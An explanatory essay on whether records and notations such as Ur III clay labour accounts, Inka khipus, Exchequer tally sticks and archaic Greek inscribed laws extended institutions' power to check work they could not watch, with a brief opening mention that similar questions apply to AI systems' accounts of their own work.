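# Did new notations and record systems extend what institutions could oversee?

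## What can a record add to an institution's power to oversee?

Oversight means checking what someone else does and acting on what one finds. Rulers, owners, courts and regulators have often had to oversee labour, money and buildings that they could not watch directly. Over some five thousand years, they have tried to make up for this with new ways of recording things, including labour accounts, written laws, double-entry books, official statistics and engineering drawings. Historians disagree about how much these records let anyone check and how often tidy records hid problems they should have exposed. The same questions now apply to artificial intelligence, since AI systems produce accounts of their own work, descriptions of what happens inside a model, and mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

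A café owner who has hired a manager and lives an hour away faces the problem of oversight on a small scale. The manager knows how many cups he sold, what he threw out and whether he opened on time, but she doesn't, and his interests differ somewhat from hers. Economists call her the principal, the person on whose behalf another acts, and him the agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting good work from an agent when watching him is expensive or impossible. The owner could judge the manager by profit alone, but profit also depends on the weather and the roadworks outside. She could pay a friend to sit in the café, but then she would have to trust the friend. She could also ask for records.

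A record is a lasting mark of an event, a quantity, a rule or a design that someone who was not there can consult later. People made records long before they could write (Yeo 2019, *The Making and Keeping of Records*), and some went on using objects as records long afterwards. In *Tenacious Letters*, the historian M.T. Clanchy describes a broken knife in the archives of Durham cathedral that stood for a gift made in the middle of the twelfth century. A short inscription on the handle names the chapel of Lowick, and an attached parchment label records the details of the gift. A knife with no writing would have meant nothing to a stranger until someone who knew the story explained it. Such an object lacks a notation, a set of shared rules by which people write and read a record.

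An overseer is the person or institution with the right to check another's work and to act on the result. Legibility is how far an outsider can read and check a matter without relying on the people involved. The café is legible to its owner to the extent that she can find out what happened there without taking the manager's word for it.

### Four things a record can do

A record can fix a fact so that nobody can later deny it, which memory cannot do. If the manager signs a delivery note for ten kilos of coffee on Monday and the supplier keeps a copy, the manager cannot claim on Friday that only eight arrived. Clanchy observes that unwritten custom can adapt to new conditions without anyone noticing a departure from precedent, which suits a community but makes it harder for a person to enforce an old promise. From the thirteenth century, plaintiffs at English common law had to bring written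 evidence of an agreement if they wanted the court to uphold it.

Records also let an overseer check one entry against another. Ten kilos of beans, at 18 grams a cup, make about 555 cups. If the bags are empty and the till shows 430 sales, 125 cups are unaccounted for. The owner cannot tell from the gap whether the manager pocketed the money, gave drinks to his friends or spoiled a lot of coffee, but she knows what to ask him about. The check works because the supplier wrote one of the figures, whereas a manager who wrote both could have made them agree.

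An owner whose twelve cafés all report in the same units can combine their records into one figure. If eleven of them lose about 5 per cent of their coffee, she learns the ordinary rate of waste, which no manager could have worked out from his own books. She can then see that a loss of more than 22 per cent at the twelfth is unusual.

Finally, a record can state in advance what someone must deliver. If a shop orders forty loaves of 800 grams by seven in the morning, anyone with scales and a clock can check whether the baker has filled the order, even a new employee who knows nothing about bread. But the order gives the employee no grounds to reject stale loaves of the right weight, because whoever wrote it did not think to mention freshness.

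### Latour, Goody and Scott

Three writers have given influential accounts of how such modest uses might add up to power over distant people and things. In *Visualisation and Cognition*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1986) looked for the simplest explanation of modern scientific culture. He studied what people did with images and paper, and rejected the idea that a new and more rational kind of mind had appeared in the sixteenth century. He called the useful kind of paper an "immutable mobile", meaning an inscription that people can carry a long way without changing it, then read and combine with others.

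In this argument, records extend oversight mainly because they can be combined. If fifty captains each send home a sketch of a stretch of coast, a clerk who has never been to sea can lay the sketches side by side and see how the whole coast fits together, which none of the captains could. An official who collects returns from every district gains the same advantage over each district. But a false sketch arrives as intact as a true one, so immutability protects only against tampering in transit. Hoeppe (2019), in *Medium, calculation, play*, raises a different difficulty, that Latour's idea does not distinguish a hand-drawn map from a machine-generated graph. An overseer would want that distinction in order to know whether to check a draughtsman or an instrument when a record is in doubt.

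In passages from 1977 that New Learning Online reprints as *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, the Cambridge anthropologist Jack Goody argued that a face-to-face group such as a household has little need of writing, while a bureaucracy depends on it to manage relations among people who do not know one another. Writing also changes how officials are chosen and how they work. Candidates sit written examinations, officials appeal to rules in a written code, and their duties separate from their private concerns. This gives an overseer a standard for judging an official that does not depend on whether the ruler likes him.

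Goody also thought writing encouraged scepticism, because a reader can go back over a text, set two statements side by side and notice that they conflict, whereas speech is gone once the speaker stops. He added that writing also encouraged "the orthodoxy of the book". In a later chapter, *The state, the bureau and the file* (1986), he compared regimes with and without writing, using the first literate states of the ancient Near East and the largely oral states of Africa. This comparison can suggest what writing contributed, but the two groups of states also differed in many other ways.

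The word legibility, in roughly the sense given above, comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In Scott's account, early rulers and their officials knew very little about who their subjects were, what they owned or what their land yielded. They governed through local elites, who had good reason to keep both resources and knowledge from the centre. The café owner has the same problem on a smaller scale. Scott describes officials addressing it in three steps. They created a common unit, such as a standard measure of land or a size class of tree, counted and classified each case in that unit, and then added the cases up. This gave them facts that nobody had known before, such as how many tuberculosis patients lived in each part of a city and on what income.

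Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765 to 1800. Exaggerating only slightly, he says that the crown was interested in a single number, the revenue a forest's timber could yield in a year. Officials who thought this way ignored leaves used for fodder and thatch, bark used for medicines and tanning, fruit, and nearly everything villagers did in the woods except poaching. Foresters came to want forests that matched their records, with trees of one species and age in straight lines. Scott offers this as a metaphor for how powerful institutions gather knowledge. It explains how a record can leave out what matters to other people, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

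Records have to leave out some detail to be useful. Scott compares state records to maps, and a map that showed every pothole would be useless. He criticizes planners who forget what they left out. He argues that any working order relies on practical local knowledge that no rulebook contains. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, employees bring production almost to a halt merely by following the written rules to the letter. The choice of what to leave out can also be arbitrary. The anthropologist Matthew Hull's *Documents and Bureaucracy* (2012), a review of research on official paperwork, reports that when the Indian state of Karnataka introduced an electronic land register, more than 1,500 forms of land tenure were reduced to 256. The likely reason is that one byte can take 256 values.

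Scott also insists that the power of a map lies with whoever uses it. The Center for Disease Control in Atlanta used reports from a network of sample hospitals to identify toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. In May 1941, under Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office used the city's unusually thorough population register and other lists to make a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The occupiers used the map to round up the city's Jews, and eventually deported 65,000 of them. In both cases, records let institutions reach people they could not otherwise have found. Whether a record increases an institution's power to oversee is therefore a separate question from whether that increase is good.

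### Do records cause the power or follow it?

All three accounts give records much of the credit, but there is a good case for giving them less, because an institution that is already strong can demand paperwork from people who would rather not supply it. Clanchy's history of medieval English literacy, *From Memory to Written Record, England 1066-1307*, tends to support this view. He argues that the demands of the royal Exchequer and the law courts compelled knights and townsmen to set up small bureaucracies, and that lay literacy grew out of these. "Making records is initially a product of distrust rather than social progress", he writes, with the Norman Conquest in mind. The conquerors already had armies and castles when they compiled Domesday Book, their survey of English landholding.

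The German sociologist Max Weber included written files in his definition of the modern office, but he doubted that they held it together. As Hull recounts, Weber thought bureaucracies outlived revolutions mainly because officials had a settled habit of following rules. He called it naive of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin to think that the French Revolution failed because it got rid of people instead of records. Goody criticised Weber for putting norms ahead of technique, but other scholars have widely challenged Goody's own argument that writing determined how organisations took shape. Researchers have since used Seshat, a databank on past societies, to test statistically the order in which writing and organisation developed in early states. Historians of accounting have long had a similar dispute over double-entry bookkeeping.

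Another doubt is that people may keep records chiefly to persuade others that all is in order. Hull's earlier study, *The file* (2003), describes how officials in Islamabad used files in what he calls the ritual construction of collective authority, a very different purpose from finding out what happened. His later review gives an example from offshore finance, where new rules required firms to establish who was setting up a company. The rules slowed the trade down, but the documents showed only that firms had taken reasonable steps to vouch for the person's identity, and did not accurately identify the person. Elsewhere, the volume of required documents has left officials knowing less than before.

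Records may still add to an institution's power despite these doubts. Power may explain why people begin to keep a record, and the record may still explain what they could do afterwards. The conquerors of England, for example, could do things with Domesday Book that they could not do with castles. To separate the effects of power and records, we would want to compare an institution before and after it adopted a record, or similar places with and without one, but there are few historical cases in which other things stayed much the same.

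### Three tests, and why survival is not one of them

The argument can be tested by asking whether overseers reached more people or places than before, whether they found more faults, and whether more parties could do the checking. A record may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a land register can bring every field in a province within an official's reach, but leave the farmer as helpless as before if only the official can read it. Scott expected something similar, since a standard format breaks local monopolies of information and gives a new advantage to those at the top who can decipher it. Hull cites research on poor and uneducated people who could not master the conventions of official forms and so were left out of government programmes meant to help them.

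The number of surviving documents would be an unreliable fourth test, because it depends on how many were kept as well as how many were made. About 2,000 charters and writs survive from Anglo-Saxon England, and tens of thousands from the thirteenth century alone. In *From Memory to Written Record*, Clanchy explains that people probably both made more documents and kept more. The two effects are hard to separate. Of 971 twelfth-century papal decretal letters with a known destination, 434 went to England. Clanchy argues that this is because English recipients were better at keeping their letters, not because the popes spent nearly half their effort on English affairs.

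A gap in the archive can mislead as badly, and record-makers have an interest in describing what came before them as backward. Clanchy admitted in *Past and Future* (2008), the magazine of the Institute of Historical Research, that Norman rhetoric had misled him in 1979 into accepting that the Anglo-Saxons had no developed literate culture. Many of their administrative documents were in English, while the normal language of record in the west was Latin.

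A document may have been made and kept without anybody reading it. Monks preserved illuminated Gospel books as sacred objects, Clanchy explains, and Irish warriors carried one early manuscript into battle as a talisman. The text was available in many other copies, and novices learned it mostly by ear. At first, people who owned charters rarely consulted them. In 1279 Edward I sent commissioners to list every village and holding in England. No other medieval government attempted a survey so broad and detailed. But returns survive in their original form from only a handful of counties, and a chronicler at Dunstable wrote of the king's surveys that "no advantage came of it". Clanchy suspects that the royal bureaucracy was collecting more information than it could process.

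Better evidence of use comes from traces of checking, such as a correction in different handwriting, a total that reappears in another office's accounts, a fine, or a lawsuit decided by a particular entry. By that standard, English charters had begun to matter by the end of Edward's reign. In the prosecutions known as *quo warranto* ("by what warrant"), the king's attorneys argued that a lord could justify a privilege only by producing a charter that specifically granted it. Few charters were that specific, so the argument threatened nearly every magnate in the country. In the 1290s the government gave way and accepted possession "from time out of mind" as a legitimate claim.

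## Did accounts on clay, cord and wood let rulers check work they could not watch?

Around 2036 BC an accountant in Umma, a city in what is now southern Iraq, drew up the yearly account of a foreman called Lu-Shara. Umma belonged to the Ur III state, which ruled southern Mesopotamia for about a century. Lu-Shara led a crew of 33 men who harvested grain, maintained canals and punted barges for the temple household of the god Shara. They worked in fields scattered across the province and took cargoes as far as Nippur, so the accountant could not have watched them. Englund (2003), in *The Year*, reconstructed the whole account from the accountant's clay tablet, which is about 16 centimetres square and which scholars call Erlenmeyer 152.

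The accountant counted in workdays, one man's labour for one day. He charged Lu-Shara with all the labour the crew owed, credited him with the labour he could show they had done, and entered the difference as a deficit.

| Entry | Workdays |
|---|---|
| Arrears from the previous year | 456 1/6 |
| Labour expected from porters | 3,000 |
| Labour expected from half-rate workers | 4,320 |
| Rest days of a sick porter, charged back | 24 |
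| Apprentices' labour in royal service | 420 |
| **Total charged** | **8,220 1/6** |
| Total credited | 6,518 1/30 |
| **Deficit** | **1,702 2/15** |

The two largest charges come from multiplying men by days. The accountant counted the year as twelve months of thirty days. Eight porters served all year and a ninth for four months, which makes 8 1/3 × 360, or 3,000 workdays. The other 24 men belonged to a category from which the household expected half the normal output, so they owed 24 × 1/2 × 360, or 4,320 workdays.

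The charge of 24 days shows how closely the accountant worked. A porter named Ea-lubi fell ill in the fifth month and stayed ill for the rest of the year, and Lu-Shara received credit for the 240 days lost. Lu-Shara also received credit for the porters' rest days, at one day in ten. This would have credited him with 24 rest days for the eight months Ea-lubi was already on sick leave, so the accountant charged them back. The 420 days are harder to explain, but Englund thinks they were a sort of tax on the foreman, since the account gives him no extra men to do the work.

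Leaving the old arrears aside, Lu-Shara could answer for about 84 per cent of what he owed that year. His deficit grew almost fourfold.

### Who sealed the receipts

Most of the credits rested on sealed receipts. When the crew finished a job, the official who had received their labour issued a small tablet that gave the number of workdays, the task and the foreman's name, and bore the impression of a cylinder seal. Lu-Shara probably collected these tablets through the year. The accountant then copied them into the account and noted whose seal each one bore. Because the receipts came from the official, a foreman could not simply write himself these credits.

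The accountant noted that he had also charged some of the labour, 29 days in the boathouse and about 290 days of earthwork, as a debt to the account of an official named Ur-e'e, who would have to answer for it in turn. Much later, bookkeepers using double entry recorded every transaction with two such entries.

Englund could check the account against twelve of its receipts, which survive in modern collections. Together they relate to more than half of the credit entries. One, sealed by an official named Lugal-hegal, is for 195 workdays of digging and irrigation, and the account has the same figure and nearly the same words. Another is for 135 workdays where the account has 177, but the accountant wrote that he was combining two sealed tablets, so the lost one was presumably for 42. A third describes 15 men working for two days, which the accountant converted to 30 workdays. Another possible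 match fits badly, because the receipt is for 18 workdays and the account has 128. Englund supposes that the accountant had other receipts for the same work.

A tablet in a private collection in Florida records the other side of the account, the transfer of a worker named Undaga into Lu-Shara's crew. This time Lu-Shara sealed the tablet himself. In both directions, whoever received the labour sealed the record and became answerable for that labour.

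An official may have sealed a record without seeing what it described. Widell's *Administrative and Archival Procedures in Early Babylonia* discusses a receipt for barley that one man collected from two places, a mill in Umma and a field outside the city. A scribe cannot have written a single tablet in both places, so he probably wrote it afterwards in the office of the official who had issued the grain. The Assyriologist Piotr Steinkeller has argued that officials produced most Ur III records in this way, sometimes long after the event. If so, a seal proves that an official accepted a figure, but not that he had counted the men.

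Widell (2009), in *Two Ur III Texts from Umma*, finds the evidence for this general claim "less than overwhelming". He published a muster list, written five years before Lu-Shara's account, that records how many workers seven foremen had supplied for royal service. An undated tablet in Illinois has the same foremen, the same numbers and the same three sick men. Widell takes it for a rough draft that a scribe used to prepare the dated list. Scribes who made such drafts did not have to rely on memory, and the muster list suggests that somebody inspected crews as well as collecting receipts for them.

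A simpler threat to independence was that a relative might seal the receipt. A receipt for 315 workdays at a reservoir bore the seal of a man named Lugal-inim-gina, which was also the name of Lu-Shara's father. The account does not show whether they were the same man.

### What the deficit meant

The accountant wrote a subtotal at the foot of each column, which helped him check his entries, and the totals agree to a fraction of a day. But the deficit depends partly on an assumption, because the credits record work that officials had confirmed, while the main charges record what a crew of that size ought to have done. A shortfall of 1,246 days in one year might mean that the men were idle, but it might also mean that the norm was unrealistic, that receipts had gone missing or that an official had refused to seal one.

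For one task, the accountant divided the volume of earth and vegetation the crew had moved by a standard daily amount, about three cubic metres per man, to get nearly 290 workdays. Anyone with a measuring rod could have gone to the site and checked the volume. For most other tasks, the account gives only the days and the type of work, so an administrator could learn that the crew had spent 195 days on irrigation but not whether water had reached the crops.

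In Englund's reading, the provincial governor or the crown treated a foreman's arrears as a debt they could call in at any time. If he fled or died, the state could take his property, slaves and family members, depending on how much he owed. Lu-Shara therefore had a strong reason to collect every receipt he was due, and presumably to press officials for generous ones. Nobody has yet found a later account that shows what became of him.

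The first entry in this account is better evidence that officials used it than the tablet's survival is. The entry is the deficit from the year before, so somebody had gone back to the old account and held Lu-Shara to it. Archivists also kept the underlying documents in baskets with clay labels, so an official could have checked a disputed entry long afterwards. One label covers thirteen years of sealed tablets about slaughtered cattle and sheep.

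### Knotted cords in the Inka empire

The Inka, who ruled much of western South America until the Spanish invasion of 1532, ran a comparable labour system without writing on clay or paper. Their subjects owed the state a number of days' work each year on its fields, herds, roads and storehouses. Officials kept the accounts on khipus, which are cords hung with rows of knotted strings. Urton and Chu (2018) explain in *The Invention of Taxation in the Inka Empire* that a knot's position gives its value. Knots at the bottom of a string count units, those in the next tier up count tens, and those above them count hundreds and thousands.

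The administration also used tens, grouping workers into units of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, each with its own head. Above these heads were some eighty provincial governors, four great lords and the king. *Information Control in the Palace of Puruchuco* (Urton and Brezine, 2007) describes how orders and reports could pass through such a hierarchy. Officials could divide an order for 1,000 workers into two lots of 500, and each of those into five lots of 100. When the work was finished, officials at each level could add up the figures from the level below and report the total upward.

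If several people kept the same record, an overseer could also compare their versions. The chronicler Garcilaso de la Vega wrote in 1609 that even the smallest community had at least four khipu keepers, who all kept the same accounts. Urton (2004), in *Concordancias y afinidades en archivos de registros de khipus*, describes two surviving khipus from the Ica region of Peru that partly match, one with 339 strings and the other with 70. Both include the run 40, 9, 57, 30, 56, 80, 21, 8, 22, 12, which can hardly be chance. But we don't know whether two keepers counted the same things separately or one copied the other's figures, and only a separate count would have exposed a miscount. A second pair has close but often different figures, and wherever they differ, the same khipu has the lower one. Urton suggests that these were counts of the same things at two different times.

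The best evidence for accounts at several levels comes from Puruchuco, a small palace near Lima. In 1956 excavators found a pot containing 21 khipus under the floor of a neighbouring building, perhaps the keeper's house. Seven of them form three levels of accounts, with two khipus at the bottom, three in the middle and two at the top. Groups of strings at one level add up to single strings at the level above. For example, three corresponding strings on a middle khipu record 1,213, 1,236 and 459, a total of 2,908, and the matching string at the top records 2,904. The 1,236 in turn represents six strings at the bottom level that add up to 1,247.

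These small errors leave little doubt that the khipus are related, but Urton and Brezine could not establish which way the numbers were passed. If local keepers were reporting work they had counted, the top khipus would have given a governor a summary that he could trace back to its parts. Urton and Brezine lean towards the opposite view, that the khipus passed orders down from outside. The strings on one middle khipu total 3,498, close enough to 3,500 to suggest a planned figure, and its three sections hold roughly two fifths, two fifths and one fifth of that. To check work against an order, an official would have needed a second record of what people had done, and none of the seven khipus can be identified as one. Nor does anyone know what the khipus counted, whether workers, days or goods.

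Claims that khipus prevented fraud come from colonial writers. Pedro Cieza de León, a Spanish traveller, wrote in 1553 that keepers presented their accounts to inspectors from Cusco, the capital, in such a way that "there could be no fraud", and that not even a pair of sandals could go missing. Chroniclers like him were in a poor position to judge. Urton and Chu point out that most early information came from nobles in Cusco instead of provincial accountants, and that the Spanish never mastered the notation. Anyone who wanted to know what a khipu contained had to ask its keeper.

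The khipus that Urton and Chu studied are less tidy than these descriptions. Excavators found 29 of them at Inkawasi, a storage site on the south coast, some still lying under peanuts, chili peppers or beans. On several, a large number comes first, followed by a fixed number and then by others that ought to make up the rest. One sum is exact, with 13,328 equal to 208 + 1,450 + 2,174 + 1,935 + 7,561. Urton and Chu think the keepers were recording a delivery, a deduction to feed the staff and the amounts that went into each store. The anthropologist Sabine Hyland suggested that the deduction might have been seed for the next year. Other sums don't match, such as a delivery of 8,149 whose parts add up to 8,434 and one of 8,173 whose parts add up to 8,121. Urton and Chu mention pilfering and loose accounting as possible reasons, though pilfering alone would not obviously produce errors in both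 directions. Whatever the cause, an inspector who could read the khipus would have found discrepancies to ask about.

### Split sticks at the English Exchequer

The English Exchequer, which handled the king's revenue, used split sticks to stop either party from changing the record of a payment. From the twelfth century into the nineteenth, its clerks recorded payments by cutting notches into a stick, with wider notches for larger sums, and then split the stick lengthwise through the notches. The sheriff or other payer took one half, the stock, and the Exchequer kept the other, the foil. When the sheriff came to settle his account, officials fitted the halves together. A notch added to one half would be missing from the other, and the grain of the wood made it hard to pass off a different stick as the matching half.

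People could use a tally without reading Latin, and neither side had to trust the other's copy. But the stick recorded only what the sheriff paid the king, so the Exchequer could not tell from it whether he had taken twice as much from the people of his county and kept the difference.

### Did states need records in order to grow?

The Ur III and Inka accounts both served large states, which raises the question of whether such states could have grown so large without them. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for a pattern in Seshat, a databank on past societies. They used 414 data points, each describing a society in one region in a given century by nine measures. Four measures concern scale (population, territory, population of the capital and levels of hierarchy), and the other five cover government, infrastructure,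 writing, types of text and money.

The nine measures tend to rise together, so the study used principal component analysis, which replaces them with a few new scores called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the nine measures. The societies differ most on the first component, which accounts for 77.2 per cent of the variance. All nine measures raise it, so it works roughly as a scale of overall complexity. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, but that is only 6.0 per cent of the total. Writing, money and texts raise it most, while territory and population lower it, so a society with a high second score has a lot of writing and money for its size.

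Shin and colleagues arranged the societies by their first score and found that the average second score fell, rose, then fell again. They concluded that societies at first grow mainly in scale, until they reach what they call the Scale Threshold. Writing, texts and money then develop faster until an Information Threshold, after which scale again grows faster. Upper Egypt around 3600 BC is near the first threshold, and Susiana, in south-western Iran, around 3000 BC is near the second.

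This is evidence about the order of events. A growing state may need writing and then grow further because of it, as the study suggests, but trade or war could also drive both growth and writing. Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of large pack animals limited the size of societies in the Americas, and so their need for writing. Their main results come from looking at plots, and the data points are a century apart, which is too long to show what an administration did with a new record. Seshat also codes what kinds of writing a society had, so a state could score well even if nobody ever compared a foreman's receipts with his account.

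Shin's *Supplementary Information* (2020) to the article describes another analysis, in which the Seshat team tried to get closer to identifying causes by using conditions in one century to predict the state of writing and texts in the next. The best predictor was how developed writing and texts already were, followed by shared language family, then money and population. So larger populations tended to precede richer information systems, but unmeasured changes could still explain the link.

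A component with 6 per cent of the variance can still contain a real pattern. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with points along a wavy line, where the first component captures the line's general direction and 98 per cent of the variance, and the second captures all the waves. But the thresholds are at best a modest departure from a much stronger tendency for everything to increase together. The societies also fall into two clusters, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Some measures have a maximum score, and Shin and colleagues allow that advanced societies may look alike simply because they have reached it. This limit could also help explain why scale appears to dominate again at the end, since a society with the top score for writing can still increase in size.

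The Inka fit the pattern badly. Of the six American regions in the sample, only theirs passed the Information Threshold, and it did so with a second score of −2.26, far below the average. The Inka built a very large state without an alphabet or coins. Either they ran it with unusually weak records, or scores based on writing and money miss much of what khipus could do.

Historians have since criticised how Seshat's researchers coded their data. *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, by Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, mainly concerns a different study, about religion. They rechecked that study's codes for religion and ritual in twelve early Chinese societies and found that fewer than a third agreed with specialists' codes. They also examined the 2018 article whose data Shin and colleagues reused. According to its main text, experts had checked all the codes, but according to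 its supplement, they did so only "when possible" or "when necessary". This is a reason for caution about the thresholds, although Slingerland and colleagues did not show that the codes for population, writing or money were wrong. Peter Turchin, who led the 2018 study, replied in *they call it coding errors* that the critics' own database also had strange codes and that Seshat's were always open to correction.

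Researchers have become somewhat more cautious in arguing for thresholds. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert (2022), in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, argued that the lack of writing, and perhaps of money, may have been a bottleneck for growth. According to *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022), they called the model tentative, partly because the Seshat database was still at an early stage. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, used the same database to follow 25 regions and estimate both the usual direction of change and the random variation around it. They found a broad drift towards larger societies with more capacity to process information. When they simulated the history of central Italy a thousand times from its position in 700 BC, the average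 followed the actual history, but individual runs varied widely.

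## Did written law make officials answerable?

Officials in Umma and the Inka empire used accounts to check the people who worked under them, while some Greek cities used writing to restrain their own officials. The oldest surviving Greek law comes from Dreros, a small city in north-eastern Crete, where masons cut it into limestone blocks between about 650 and 600 BC. It concerns the kosmos, the city's chief official, whose duties included judging disputes.

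In the translation in Politeia's *Law of Dreros on the prohibition of holding the office of kosmos*, the four-line text opens with "Thus has the polis decided", where polis means a city and its political community. A man who had served as kosmos could not serve again for ten years. If he did, he owed a double fine every time he acted as a judge, he became *akrestos* ("useless") for the rest of his life, and everything he did as kosmos was void. The last line lists those who had to swear an oath, namely the kosmos, the damioi (a board), and "the Twenty of the city" (perhaps a council).

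Historians disagree about whether *akrestos* means that the man lost all his political rights or only that he could never hold office again. The text does not name anyone who would bring the charge or collect the fine. Making his decisions void needed less enforcement, because people with disputes had good reason to avoid an unlawful kosmos whose rulings had no force.

Seelentag (2009), in *Regeln für den Kosmos*, finds the usual reading hard to believe, because it has a man judging cases for a whole term although the law makes all his judgments worthless. He suggests that the law also forbade a former kosmos to go on judging like a kosmos after his term. People with a quarrel may well have preferred a ruling from a powerful man to one from a weaker man who held the post. The classicists Michael Gagarin and Paula Perlman object, as Politeia reports, that the verb almost certainly means "to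 serve as kosmos". On either reading, the lawmakers expected that a powerful man might ignore the limit.

### What writing added to the rule

The marketplace at Dreros measured only 23 metres by 40, and everyone who used it could have remembered that a kosmos had to wait before holding office again. Writing did more to preserve the details. Without a written text, a powerful man's friends might have come to remember the ten-year wait as five, or forgotten that he stood to lose his rights as well as his money. To apply the rule, people also had to know when a man had last held office. Several historians think the city may have kept lists of past office-holders, though none survives.

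Other Cretan cities wrote rules that would have been harder to remember. Gagarin's *The laws of Crete* compares the Dreros law with a sixth-century BC law from Gortyn, a larger city. At Gortyn, a kosmos had to wait three years before holding the same office again, the magistrate for foreigners five, and officials called gnomones ten. The law has no oath and no penalty for breaking these limits. At Axos, priests who took more from a sacrifice than the written rules allowed had to pay one stater, a silver coin, for each sacrifice, and twice the value of the meat. An accuser could compare what a priest had taken with what the law allowed.

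### Who wanted such laws?

One explanation for written law is that ordinary people demanded fixed rules because their leaders judged unfairly. Wallace's *Equality, the Dêmos, and Law in Archaic Greece* cites the poet Hesiod, who complained of "gift-swallowers" giving crooked verdicts at about the time the first laws were written. Wallace argues that written law appeared soon after an abusive aristocracy did, and partly in response to it. However, the clearest statements that written law gives rich and poor equal justice came much later. In a play of the 420s BC, Euripides has the hero Theseus make this claim in praise of Athens. Gagarin found no early evidence that Greeks thought written laws were fairer than what came before.

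Many historians instead see the Dreros law as a pact within the elite. Seelentag suggests that a kosmos earned fees for his judgments, as the elders do in Homer, and gained standing with every quarrel he settled. If the same few men kept the office, their rivals would miss out on both the fees and the standing. In such a small community, a ten-year wait between terms would have given many of the eligible men a turn. The length of the ban fits this aim better than it fits a wish to hold officials to account, since even a short break between terms would have been enough for that.

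Gagarin puts more weight on the opening words, where he thinks the community was asserting that it, and no single leader, made the rules. But "the polis" might mean an assembly of all the citizens or a smaller body acting in their name, and an aristocratic council could have used the same phrase. Wallace adds that a pact among aristocrats would have benefited everyone else if it kept their feuds from turning violent. So the text is consistent with all three motives, and no other record of the decision survives to settle the matter.

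### Could people read the laws?

Gagarin, in *Writing Greek Law*, argues that the Greeks were unusual in writing laws for a large part of the community to use. His evidence is mostly physical. Cities put laws in sanctuaries and marketplaces, often in large letters, and masons sometimes cut lines or dots between the words, which would have helped inexperienced readers. People who couldn't read could ask someone to read the laws to them.

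A reviewer in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2009) thought Gagarin had overstated how easy inscribed laws were to read. One early law at Gortyn ran along the temple wall for 30 to 40 metres by Gagarin's own estimate. Another had two lines running in opposite directions, so a reader had to walk along at least two sides of the temple and then back. On stones from Chios, Eretria and Cleonae, some of the text runs vertically near the ground, and at Tiryns a mason cut a law into the wall of a dim covered passage. Gortyn had hundreds of legal inscriptions, and its later laws often refer readers to "what is written" without giving its location. The reviewer thought people depended on the mnamones, officials whose job was to remember rules and judgments.

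The historian Rosalind Thomas also doubts that early inscriptions were texts for private readers. In her account, few people read well, and spoken and written law existed side by side. A University of Oxford handout on Spartan law cites her work for the point that people could learn a written law by hearing it. This weakens the link between literacy and oversight, because one reader could inform a crowd. But reading aloud also gave the reader power, since his listeners had to trust him to read the right clause and leave nothing out.

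Whitley, in *Archaic Cretan Inscriptions*, goes further and treats the laws as objects as well as texts. His best example is the Gortyn Code, a fifth-century BC collection of laws that is the longest surviving Greek inscription. It filled a curved wall that the city built for it. Related rules stand far apart and some are inconsistent, so it would have been awkward to consult. Whitley thinks it presented the majesty of the law to a population that mostly could not read. Archaeologists found the Dreros laws at the bottom of a cistern, and Whitley believes that soldiers from the rival city of Lyttos threw them there when they destroyed Dreros soon after 200 BC. This would show that the stones still mattered to people four centuries after they were carved, but not what the first lawmakers wanted from them.

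The Gortyn Code was a working law as well as a monument. One clause deals with a kosmos, an official, who seizes a person whose status is in dispute. The injured party could take him to court only after he left office, but the penalty ran from the day of the seizure.

### The audit at Athens

Athens made every official face a hearing of this kind, whether or not anyone had complained. The fullest description of this audit, the *euthynai*, is in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his pupils wrote in the 320s BC. While officials were serving, ten councillors picked by lot checked their accounts in each of the ten periods of the political year. On leaving office, each man submitted his accounts to a separate board of ten accountants, also picked by lot, who had thirty days to examine them. The accountants then brought him before a court, usually of 501 jurors. If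 the jurors convicted him of theft or bribery, he paid ten times the sum involved. For lesser misconduct he paid the sum itself, or double if he paid late.

People could then complain about anything else the official had done. Ten other officials, one for each Athenian tribe, sat in the marketplace beside the statues of the tribal heroes. For three days after the court hearing (some editors correct the text to thirty), anyone could hand one of them a whitened board with the complainant's name, the name of the accused, the offence and a proposed penalty. If the official who received the board thought the charge sound, he passed it to other magistrates, who could take the case to court.

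The orator Aeschines, in a speech of 330 BC, explained how Athens kept officials within reach until they had passed their audits. They could not leave the country, make a will or dedicate their property to a god. Even an official who had handled no public money had to submit a statement that he had received and spent none. When the accounts came to court, a herald asked whether anyone wished to accuse the official.

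Nobody knows how many officials failed the audit. The *Constitution of the Athenians* puts the number of officials at about 700 in the fifth century, and the 500 councillors were audited too. If all of them submitted separate accounts, each accountant had about 120 to examine in thirty days, so most hearings must have been short. The cases we know about are the sensational ones. In 343 BC Demosthenes used the audit to prosecute Aeschines for taking bribes on an embassy to Philip of Macedon three years earlier. Aeschines won, by thirty votes according to one ancient report. The dispute was about his motives and what he had told the Athenians, and an account of his expenses could not have settled it.

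The audit could also fail when jurors and citizens didn't want to know. Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, says that Pericles entered ten talents in his accounts as spent on what was necessary. People believed he had bribed a Spartan adviser to have an invading army withdrawn, and they accepted the entry without asking questions. The historian Polybius wrote in the second century BC that Greek officials could not be trusted with a single talent, even with ten clerks, ten seals and twenty witnesses to check them.

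### The ban on unwritten law

In 403 BC the Athenians restored their democracy after a brutal oligarchy and completed a revision of their laws. One of the new rules barred officials from using an unwritten law in any matter. Andocides had a clerk read it out when he was on trial a few years later. "Unwritten" may have covered both old customs and any written law that the revisers had left out. Under a related rule, no decree of the council or assembly could override a law.

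Gagarin describes the change using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's term "rule of recognition", a test for whether something counts as law. Once Athens had such a test, a citizen challenging an official could demand to know which law the official was applying. If the official had no written law to cite, he was in the wrong, however old the custom he was following. Jurors did not have to read well, because a clerk read the relevant laws aloud in court.

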